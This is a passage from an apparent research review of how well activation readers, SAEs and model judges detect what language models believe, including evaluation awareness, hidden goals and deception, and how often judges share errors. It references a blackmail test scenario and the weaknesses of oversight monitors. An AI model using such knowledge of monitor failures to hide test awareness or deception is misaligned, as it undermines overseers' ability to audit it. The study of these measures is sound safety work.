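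The steering result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the explainer reads, so an explainer that reads activations well should mention testing even if the subject has not come to believe anything. Steering away from awareness is more informative because it shows the original reports depended on something along that direction.

The realistic prompts avoid this problem because they change only the input. But Šekrst and Geld point out that all three results would look the same if the activation represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. A subject could represent that a question looks like an exam without representing that it is being tested. Researchers could separate the two by varying them independently, for instance by giving the subject exam questions that a student plausibly pasted from homework. Planting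 evaluation awareness in a subject provides a known answer to check against, but only for that subject.

Even if the measure tracks the belief, its absolute value means little. Suppose each explanation from a suspicious subject has a 1% chance of showing the suspicion. Sampling 50 tokens would then flag 39% of the transcripts, and sampling 100 would flag 63%, with no change in the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the 50-token rule arbitrary and warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the subject suspects a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

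The NLA measure can also miss a suspicion of being tested that the subject states in writing. On the blackmail test, the measure detected this suspicion less often than the subject stated it. In long responses, the 50 explained tokens often fell outside the relevant passage, but explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either.

The method may work less well on small models. In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, Bai reports joint work from June 2026 that tested Qwen2.5-7B on 200 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The NLA and an activation oracle each showed evaluation awareness on fewer than 5% of prompts, while the subject model reported it more often when asked directly. That higher rate is not necessarily more accurate, because asking a model about evaluation can make it suspect that it is being evaluated.

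The oracle in this study also appears to have once mistaken its own situation for the subject's. It justified its answer by pointing to the "structured format and specific layer mention", which it said suggested a controlled environment. But the layer number and the row of placeholders were only in the oracle's prompt. Bai saw this mistake only in an oracle trained for the study, not in the released oracles, which had been trained on more tasks.

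### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Changing the prompt is often easier than changing activations. When Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, one obvious possible cause was the word "vodka" in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with "champagne", and the subject still answered in Russian. An explanation that helps someone predict the results of such edits has passed a demanding test, even if nobody can directly check its claims about the subject's internals.

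Karvonen, Ong and colleagues turned this idea into a large benchmark in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They sampled 30 responses from the subject model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour. Opus then tried different edits to the prompt to find the cause, and the subject model answered each edited prompt 30 times.

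In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that returns a random number. The parameter names are misleading, because `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a claim that an edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, counted it as false if the change was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator had thought each of them worth testing. After the researchers removed vague, irreproducible and confounded cases, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

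A predictor model then received the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with labelled features. It could not edit the prompt or change the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance).

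| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The results for a second subject, Qwen3-8B, were similar. Allowing more calls or more tokens per call did not help, and neither did leaving Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts and settings overnight.

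The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find planted quirks. Karvonen and colleagues point out that these quirks often appear in the activations and nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name. The predictor already has that text but lacks evidence about whether it caused the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a possible defence of these tools, that they are meant to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked for five possible causes. For the unexpected Russian, Claude Opus 4.1 named mismatched training data as its first guess in 9 of 10 attempts. For every behaviour and both models, the cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. People who knew the answers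 wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but the test suggests that the NLA was not essential for coming up with these hypotheses.

### Why the tools gave no advantage

The predictor may have ignored useful evidence, the tools may have failed to extract it, or the activations may not have contained it.

The predictor did respond to the tools. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. More than four-fifths of these changes were towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

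Some changes were for good reasons. Gemma had explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, but it was a by-product of the program that generated the code. The NLA's explanations mentioned compiler optimisation throughout but never mentioned the generating program. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised an association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding context.

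In another case, Gemma had to choose a channel on the streaming site Twitch and copied "xqc" from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's explanations described famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would not change Gemma's choice. Without the NLA, it had identified that setting as the only place where the name appeared.

A better predictor might avoid mistakes like this, but the predictor was probably not the main problem, at least for the NLA, because the explanations gave it little useful information. Karvonen and colleagues checked the NLA's output for each of 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that the edited factor caused the behaviour for only 3 of them (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by just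 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed.

Deciding between the tools and the activations is harder. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) provides some evidence that the activations contain relevant information. The researchers asked two open models whether a story's author was in the wrong, with and without a remark that the user thought so. The remark lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a search of 500 of its responses found only 113 that acknowledged the remark. For a Gemma model, the search found 4.

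Im and colleagues kept the response fixed and compared the probabilities of each next token with and without the remark. They then copied activations from one condition into the other at the tokens of the final question and at "filler" tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. This reproduced 16% of the remark's effect in Gemma and 19% in DeepSeek. Copying activations at the same number of random tokens reproduced between one-half and one-eighth as much, depending on the comparison.

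The remark therefore leaves a trace in the activations that influences the answer, often without any mention in the text. A reader of the activations could not necessarily have predicted this influence, because the trace may represent only that the user disapproves of the author. Whether a different trace would have changed the answer depends on how the later layers use it, and so on the subject's weights, which a reader of one activation does not receive. Im and colleagues found the influence by intervening, which the predictors in the benchmark could not do. Most of the effect also lay outside the tokens that the researchers copied.

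Neither oracles nor NLAs are trained on questions about cause and effect, so it is not surprising that their outputs don't mention causes. Better general training has not solved the problem so far. The predictor did no better when Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Qwen3-8B on additional data similar to that of Bauer and colleagues. A more direct approach would be to train a reader on the results of the prompt edits.

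Karvonen and colleagues came close to this when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits. They trained each model on data about itself and on the same data about the other. A model that predicts its own behaviour computes the relevant activations as it reads the transcript, so it should have an advantage if those activations contain useful information beyond the text. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Li, Guo and colleagues found this advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, in which the edit always removes a hint about the answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may appear on varied tasks only with more training data.

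The benchmark also cannot show how much room there was for improvement. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them, so a score of 0.81 from the transcript alone might be close to the limit. Investigators also need the tools least in these cases, because anyone with access to the subject can run the edit. The result matters more for questions such as whether a hidden suspicion of being tested made Opus 4.6 decline to blackmail Kyle. The suspicion can appear in an NLA's explanation, but the evidence so far gives little reason to trust the explanation on whether the suspicion changed the decision. To find that out, an investigator would have to suppress the suspicion and see what the subject does.

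## When several models make the same mistake

Interventions take time, and for some claims it isn't clear which one to run. An easier check is to see whether a second explainer agrees with the first. Kim, Lee and colleagues, for example, gave each SAE feature a consensus score based on how much the labels from three explainers overlapped. But explainers may agree because they are all right or because they have all made the same mistake, and we can't tell which from their answers alone.

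### What agreement is worth

Suppose that two judges each decide whether a subject model is hiding something, and that they are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first judge is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the other judge. The probability that both are wrong is the average of *E*₁*E*₂. The covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂ is this average minus *p*₁*p*₂, and their correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives

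P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the rate at which both judges would err if their errors were independent. The remaining term comes from their tendency to fail on the same cases. If each judge errs 20% of the time, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Judges disagree | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
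|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 24% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

When explainers make the same mistakes, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. At these error rates, if two explainers agree 84% of the time rather than 68%, the answers they agree on are wrong more than twice as often.

Shared error does the most damage when the thing reported is rare. Suppose one subject model in ten has a hidden goal, and each judge misses 20% of hidden goals and reports a hidden goal in 20% of the models without one. One positive report raises the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 31%. A positive report from a second judge raises it to 64% if the judges' errors are independent, but only to 40% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

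Agreement on an open-ended question can be better evidence, because there are more ways to be wrong. If two activation readers answer "leaf" when asked for a secret word, coincidence is unlikely. But this holds only if wrong answers vary, and often they don't. The readers that Torrielli and colleagues tested often fell back on generic words, so two readers that agree on "password" are probably both wrong.

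Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

*n*(effective) = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ̄*)

Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

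The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 91% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0% overall and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Some of these errors are debatable. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and deliberately included many items that the annotators disagreed on. The judges may share a reasonable interpretation of some of those items. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall on any dataset.

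### How often models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. For 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

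Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and unrelated models may choose the same ones. The measure also doesn't include how often both models are wrong. It is useless for yes/no claims, because two wrong answers are always the same.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on an older measure that uses every item and corrects for chance:

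*κ* = (*c*(observed) − *c*(expected)) / (1 − *c*(expected))

The observed value is the share of items on which the models are both right or both wrong, and the expected value is what that share would be if the models erred independently at the same rates. For two judges that each err 20% of the time, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the observed value is 0.84, then *κ* is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5, which matches the correlation in the table above.

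This older measure treats two models as alike even if they give different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues therefore replace the observed value with the average over questions of

Σ *p*₁(*o*) · *p*₂(*o*)

where *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the probabilities that the models assign to option *o*. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities. They adjust the expected value to match, by assuming that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 still means that the models are no more alike than their accuracy implies.

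By this measure, more capable models make more similar mistakes. Judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after correction for accuracy. Faulty answer keys could partly explain why similarity rises with capability. When the key is wrong and two models both answer correctly, the measure counts a shared error. Such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models.

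In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether judges with different designs make different mistakes. They compared Jev, the fixed-answer model that Chen used as a scorer, and a similar model from Perplexity called the Decider with three ordinary language models. The comparison used seven sets of human ratings, such as grades for learners' essays. From each set, they took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts and checked the language models' verdicts on the same items.

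The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), whereas independent errors would have produced about 50% agreement. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. The estimates for independent errors come from how often each language model gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human rating, so they account for a shared tendency to grade harshly.

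The human ratings may again be unreliable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with one another. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Rao and Callison-Burch cannot separate these causes from the effects of similar training. Whatever the cause, an investigator who used a second judge to check Jev's most confident verdicts would have caught almost none of the errors.

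Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether reading models' activations instead of their answers avoids shared mistakes. They asked 15 open models from five families whether a series of claims was true, and trained probes to make the same judgment from each model's activations. They measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. Because the models said yes too readily, the researchers adjusted the threshold for each model's answers so that the model accepted as many claims as its probe did.

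| How the researchers read the models | Both accept a false claim | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Probes | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

The probes shared fewer errors than the text outputs did, almost entirely because they were more accurate. The correlation between the probes' errors was 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the text outputs, and with another type of probe it was clearly higher than for text. The probes in each pair had learned from the same labelled examples, which could have caused some of the shared errors. But when Gorbett and colleagues trained them on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by only 0.04 for one type of probe and did not fall for the other.

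### From claims to explanations of internals

These studies used questions, claims and ratings with reference answers. None measured how often two explainers give the same wrong account of a feature or an activation, so their figures may not apply to explanations. Explanations are free text, so two wrong ones can differ in many ways, which should make matching errors rarer. But explainers often work from the same evidence. If three explainers see the same snippets about business, all three may write "business competition" for a feature that makes the subject model write about war. They would then agree because of the choice of snippets, and explainers with completely independent training would have made the same mistake.

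*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. Its evaluators saw several snippets for a feature and had to find the one that did not belong. The study compared the evaluators' accuracy on each of 56 features. Apart from one small model that did badly, the language models' scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another and at 0.77 to 0.84 with a person's.

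The models may therefore find some features confusing for reasons that people don't share. But the person answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature, while each model answered 100, so random variation in the human scores could explain the gap. Also, two evaluators who find the same features hard may still pick different wrong snippets.

Researchers could measure shared errors directly by planting known features in subject models, giving several explainers the same activations, and counting how often they fail together. This would take more subjects than most such studies have used. With 20 subjects and two explainers that each err 20% of the time, the expected number of joint failures is 0.8 if the errors are independent and 2.4 if they have a correlation of 0.5. That difference is too small to detect reliably. With 200 subjects, the expected numbers are 8 and 24.

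### Choosing between a copy of the subject and an unrelated model

Explainers that read activations are usually closely related to their subject models. Karvonen and colleagues built each reader from either the model it reads or the model its subjects were fine-tuned from. Natural language autoencoders also start as copies of the subject. A copy already represents information in the subject's format, while an unrelated model first has to learn a mapping from the subject's activations to its own.

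To measure how much this matters, Li, Guo and colleagues trained several explainers to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B from the features' directions alone. They then tested the explainers on new features and on whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training. The table gives the average simulation scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
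| Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of the subject | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with the mapping trained beforehand | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| No explainer, reusing the label of the most similar training feature | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The copy and the close relative did about equally well. Llama-3.1-70B belongs to the same family and is far more capable, but it was the worst explainer until the researchers trained a mapping from the subject's activations to its own. With that mapping, it matched the copy on new features. On whole activations, it still did worse than reusing the label of the most similar training feature. Having similar activations seems to matter more than belonging to the same family or being more capable.

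A copy also needs less training data. With less than 1% of the training features, the copy reached at least 71% of its final score on every measure, while Qwen reached at most 66%.

In another test, the explainers had to predict what Qwen3-8B would do after an intervention. A copy of Qwen predicted the effect of swapping an activation exactly right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the intervention removed a hint from a multiple-choice question, the copy scored 83% and Llama 58%. The hint task did not involve inserting an activation, so an easier mapping cannot explain the copy's lead there. But the copy can work out what it would answer without the hint, and its answer will usually match the subject's.

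Li, Guo and colleagues describe these results as privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own internals better than other models can. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that the pattern follows from the architecture, because a model always computes with its own representations and any other model needs an extra alignment step. The advantage therefore doesn't show that a model can inspect its own states in the way people mean by introspection.

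Singh and colleagues also tested claims that models notice when researchers inject a concept into their activations. They added a condition in which they injected nothing but prompted the model to be obsessed with the concept. Gemma-3-27B never reported an injection when nothing unusual had happened. It reported an injection in 11% of trials with a real one and in 49% of trials with the obsessive prompt. The model may have detected something odd without being able to tell whether the cause was in its activations.

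Copies are still useful despite this objection, because an investigator needs accurate explanations, not introspection. But the objection does mean that a model's account of itself deserves no special trust. The copy's accuracy comes from a convenient format and from behaving like the subject, and either can fail.

Sharing the subject's knowledge can help or harm an explainer, depending on the task. Suppose the subject wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the explainer is a copy of the subject. If an investigator asks the copy what the subject believes, it may say "Sydney" from its own memory and be right without having examined the subject. If the investigator asks whether the subject's answer is true, the same belief leads the copy to approve the mistake.

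Fine-tuning the subject removes the advantage in the first case, because the copy's guesses still reflect the original model. A reader may then give the answer the subject would have given before fine-tuning, much as the reader in the PersonaQA experiments gave the country that a person's name suggested. This is a serious weakness for auditing, which often aims to find out what fine-tuning has changed. Training the reader on the fine-tuned subject may not help, since the readers that Bersia and Gaintseva trained this way became worse at naming the secret word.

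An unrelated explainer avoids some of these problems, but it may not be as independent as it seems. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing probes from different model families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the other type of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an investigator would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

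A sensible compromise is to have a copy of the subject model read the activations and an unrelated, more capable model check the copy's claims against the transcript. This would catch invented quotations and factual mistakes that the copy shares with the subject, but not false claims about the subject's internal state, because the second model has no access to that state.

### Reducing and detecting shared error

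Better ways of combining verdicts do not help much. Kohli weighted the judges by accuracy and used a statistical model of their individual errors, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Rao and Callison-Burch let Jev or the Decider decide the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to an inexpensive language model. This saved money, but accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than the best single judge's.

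Choosing a more accurate judge usually helps more than choosing a less similar one. The two judges in the earlier example each err 20% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and both are wrong in 12% of cases. Replacing one with a judge from another family that errs 25% of the time, with a correlation of 0.4, only lowers that to 11.9%. If the replacement errs 10% of the time, both are wrong in 8% of cases, even with a correlation of 0.5.

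When explainers share evidence, an investigator can also give each one a different random sample of snippets, so that their agreement doesn't depend on one unlucky sample. This takes little extra work, but it won't help if the text the snippets are drawn from lacks the relevant examples, or if a feature's effect on the output differs from what activates it.

Researchers can plant mistakes to measure how often a particular panel errs together. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this with deliberately corrupted factual claims. It measures how often the judges accept the same false claim, then has the riskiest accepted claims checked against evidence. This approach has the same weakness as planting features in subject models, because judges may find artificial mistakes easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

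*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses disagreements between judges to prove that a panel is unreliable, without needing reference answers. If two judges disagree on 30 of 100 yes/no claims, they have made at least 30 errors between them, so they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. The alarm is never false if each claim has a correct answer. But it doesn't show which judge is at fault, and it cannot detect a mistake on which the judges agree.

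Gorbett and colleagues can detect some of those mistakes by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two judges each accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose both judges accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim too. The check proves that they share at least 6 errors. In the other 4 pairs, at least one judge accepts only the false claim. That judge's answers are consistent, so the check cannot count the shared error.

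The same idea could work for activation readers. An investigator could ask two readers whether the subject is hiding a word, then ask them separately whether it is hiding nothing. If both readers answer "No" to both questions, or "Yes" to both, they share an error. This would expose the Qwen readers' pattern of answering "No" to everything. The check is less useful for models that treat opposites consistently, as some probes learn to do. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, it revealed between 5% and 77% of the probes' shared errors, depending on the dataset and type of probe.

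Investigators who can review only some of the agreed claims by hand need to know which to check first. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on both models' activations to rank the claims that both probes had accepted. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only about 0.65 on new ones. On the familiar datasets, ranking the claims with more accurate probes did better, at 0.90. Combining the two models' activations gave no advantage over using the better model alone, so even for finding shared errors, improving the judge helped more than adding a second one.

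Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from methods that fail for different reasons. If one explainer labels a feature as promoting writing about war, getting the same label from a second explainer with the same snippets adds little evidence compared with an experiment in which amplifying the feature makes the subject write about war. The experiment can also go wrong, especially if another model scores the results, but a misleading choice of snippets cannot affect what the subject writes.

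## Correcting for the errors of model judges and investigating agents

Researchers who cannot eliminate a judge's errors can still measure them and correct the judge's count. The correction is simple, but it depends on error rates that vary between subject models and take a lot of work to measure well. Errors by agents that run whole investigations are harder to correct for, because the agents make many judgments and researchers usually grade only the final report.

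### From a judge's count to a rate

Suppose that a judge flags deception in 14% of a subject's transcripts. The observed rate depends on the true rate and on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If both error rates are known, we can solve for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. If the judge flags 14% of transcripts and has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, the estimate is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04/0.60, or about 6.7%. In 1,000 transcripts, about 67 would be deceptive. The judge would correctly flag 47 of them and wrongly flag 93 of the other 933, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false.

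*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overestimates how often rare traits occur and underestimates how often common ones do. For this judge, false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate is 25%. Safety researchers often look for behaviour that is much rarer than that, so their raw counts will tend to be too high. The correction applies only to the total and does not show which flagged transcripts are deceptive.

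Now suppose that the same judge flags 20% of the transcripts from a second subject, which may be no more deceptive than the first. If the judge's specificity on these transcripts is only about 0.84, perhaps because the subject's honest answers often discuss deception, a true rate of 6.7% would produce an observed rate of 20%. A researcher who reused the specificity of 0.90 would get a corrected rate of 16.7% and conclude that the second subject deceives two and a half times as often as the first. The six-point drop in specificity causes a ten-point error in the estimate because the formula divides by 0.60.

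### Measuring the judge separately for each subject

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that this can go badly wrong with real models. The subject models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each subject's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The judge's sensitivity was 0.99 for Qwen but only 0.75 for Gemma, and its specificity was below 0.40 for both.

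Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows what a researcher would have concluded from the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates measured on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates measured on each subject | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
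| PPI++, with labels for each subject | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

Applying Qwen's error rates to both subjects made the estimate much worse than no correction, and its interval excluded the true value. Measuring the error rates separately for each subject removed this overconfidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. For Gemma, the judge's Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.09, and a judge that guesses at random would score 0. The correction divides by *J*, so a value this close to zero magnifies small sampling errors.

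The last method, PPI++, starts from a sample of the subject's outputs that people have labelled, and uses the judge only to adjust the result:

estimated rate = labelled rate + *λ* (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the labelled outputs)

The weight *λ* shrinks as the judge gets worse, so if the judge is useless, the estimate relies on the human labels alone. In the biology test, the estimate correctly showed Gemma ahead, but the lead was still too large.

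Which method to use depends largely on where the labelled cases come from. PPI++ relies on the labelled sample resembling the outputs under investigation. Lee and colleagues show that methods of this type become biased when the trait's frequency differs between the two, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate avoids this bias if the judge's error rates stay the same. So an investigator with a random sample of the subject's own transcripts should usually prefer PPI++. With planted features, the researchers decide how many subjects have the trait, so they need the Rogan–Gladen formula. They also have to assume that planted and natural cases are equally hard to judge.

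The same caution applies when comparing one subject model across settings, as in Anthropic's comparison of evaluation awareness on coding problems and in ordinary conversations.

### How many labels a correction needs

Error rates measured on a few labelled cases are themselves uncertain. Lee and colleagues combine this uncertainty with the usual sampling error:

variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² · *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *p*² · *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

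Here *r* is the observed rate in *n* transcripts and *p* is the corrected rate. The sensitivity *s* comes from *m*₁ labelled cases with the trait, and the specificity *c* comes from *m*₀ cases without it.

In the example with an observed rate of 14%, suppose that the judge graded 1,000 transcripts and people labelled 50 cases with the trait and 50 without it. The corrected rate is 6.7%, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 20%. More than 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds of case. Under their rule, about 78 of the 100 labels would go to cases without the trait, which would lower the upper end of the interval to about 18%. Even with 500 labelled cases without the trait and 50 with it, the interval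 would still run from 1% to 12%.

Someone who can label transcripts by reading them might do better without the judge. Labelling 100 random transcripts from this subject by hand would give an interval of roughly 2% to 12%, about as narrow as the one that took 550 labels with the judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than any of the judges. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to be worth using. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% before a corrected judge can beat the same number of human labels, even when the trait is present in half the cases.

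Model judges are still necessary when people cannot label a case by reading it, as with a subject model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. The investigator then has to calibrate the judge on subject models with planted suspicions or do without a calibrated rate.

Small samples can also make the formula return impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the titles models recommended were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, people had labelled only three titles as missing, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring agents that handled customer transactions reported no defects in a batch where human review confirmed 23. The formula cannot recover those missed defects, because its numerator is never positive when the observed rate is zero, however low the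 judge's sensitivity.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles the uncertainty well. Its judge decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The researchers computed intervals by repeatedly resampling both the papers and the judge's error rates and recalculating the corrected rate of similar pairs. They also state their assumption that the error rates were constant across all 65,704 pairs. Still, the specificity estimate is based on three errors in 94 cases, so the rate of false matches could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. For a kind of pair that is rarely similar, this range could be larger than the rate of similar pairs.

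*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that researchers report sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each subject, with intervals, and state whether they used the same error rates for different subjects. If *J* is low or clearly differs between subjects, it advises them to weaken their claim rather than look for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

### Judges that prefer their own family

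One reason a judge's error rates differ between subjects is that it may be related to some of them. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 clinical questions that doctors had submitted. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

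bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the author's own judge

All the judges rank the same answers, so a model that writes good answers doesn't appear more biased towards its own work. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. This preference persisted when the judges had no grading criteria. In simulated conversations with patients, the preference was about half as large.

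The judges may have recognised their own work, but a judge may also approve an answer because it shares the false beliefs of the model that wrote it. The effect for an investigator is similar in either case, because the judge is too lenient towards a subject model that resembles it.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preference extends to other models in the same family. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared pairs of answers that they had not written. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measured answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's were the worst. By this measure, the Qwen judge looked biased by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge looked fair. When the paper instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both showed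 a preference of 7.6 points, and the other two families showed preferences of 3.4 and 8.4 points.

The judges' preference for answers from their own model family did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human judgments of quality, although the two human raters agreed on only two-thirds of the items. Much of the preference seems to come from familiarity. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family as to other answers, and controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%.

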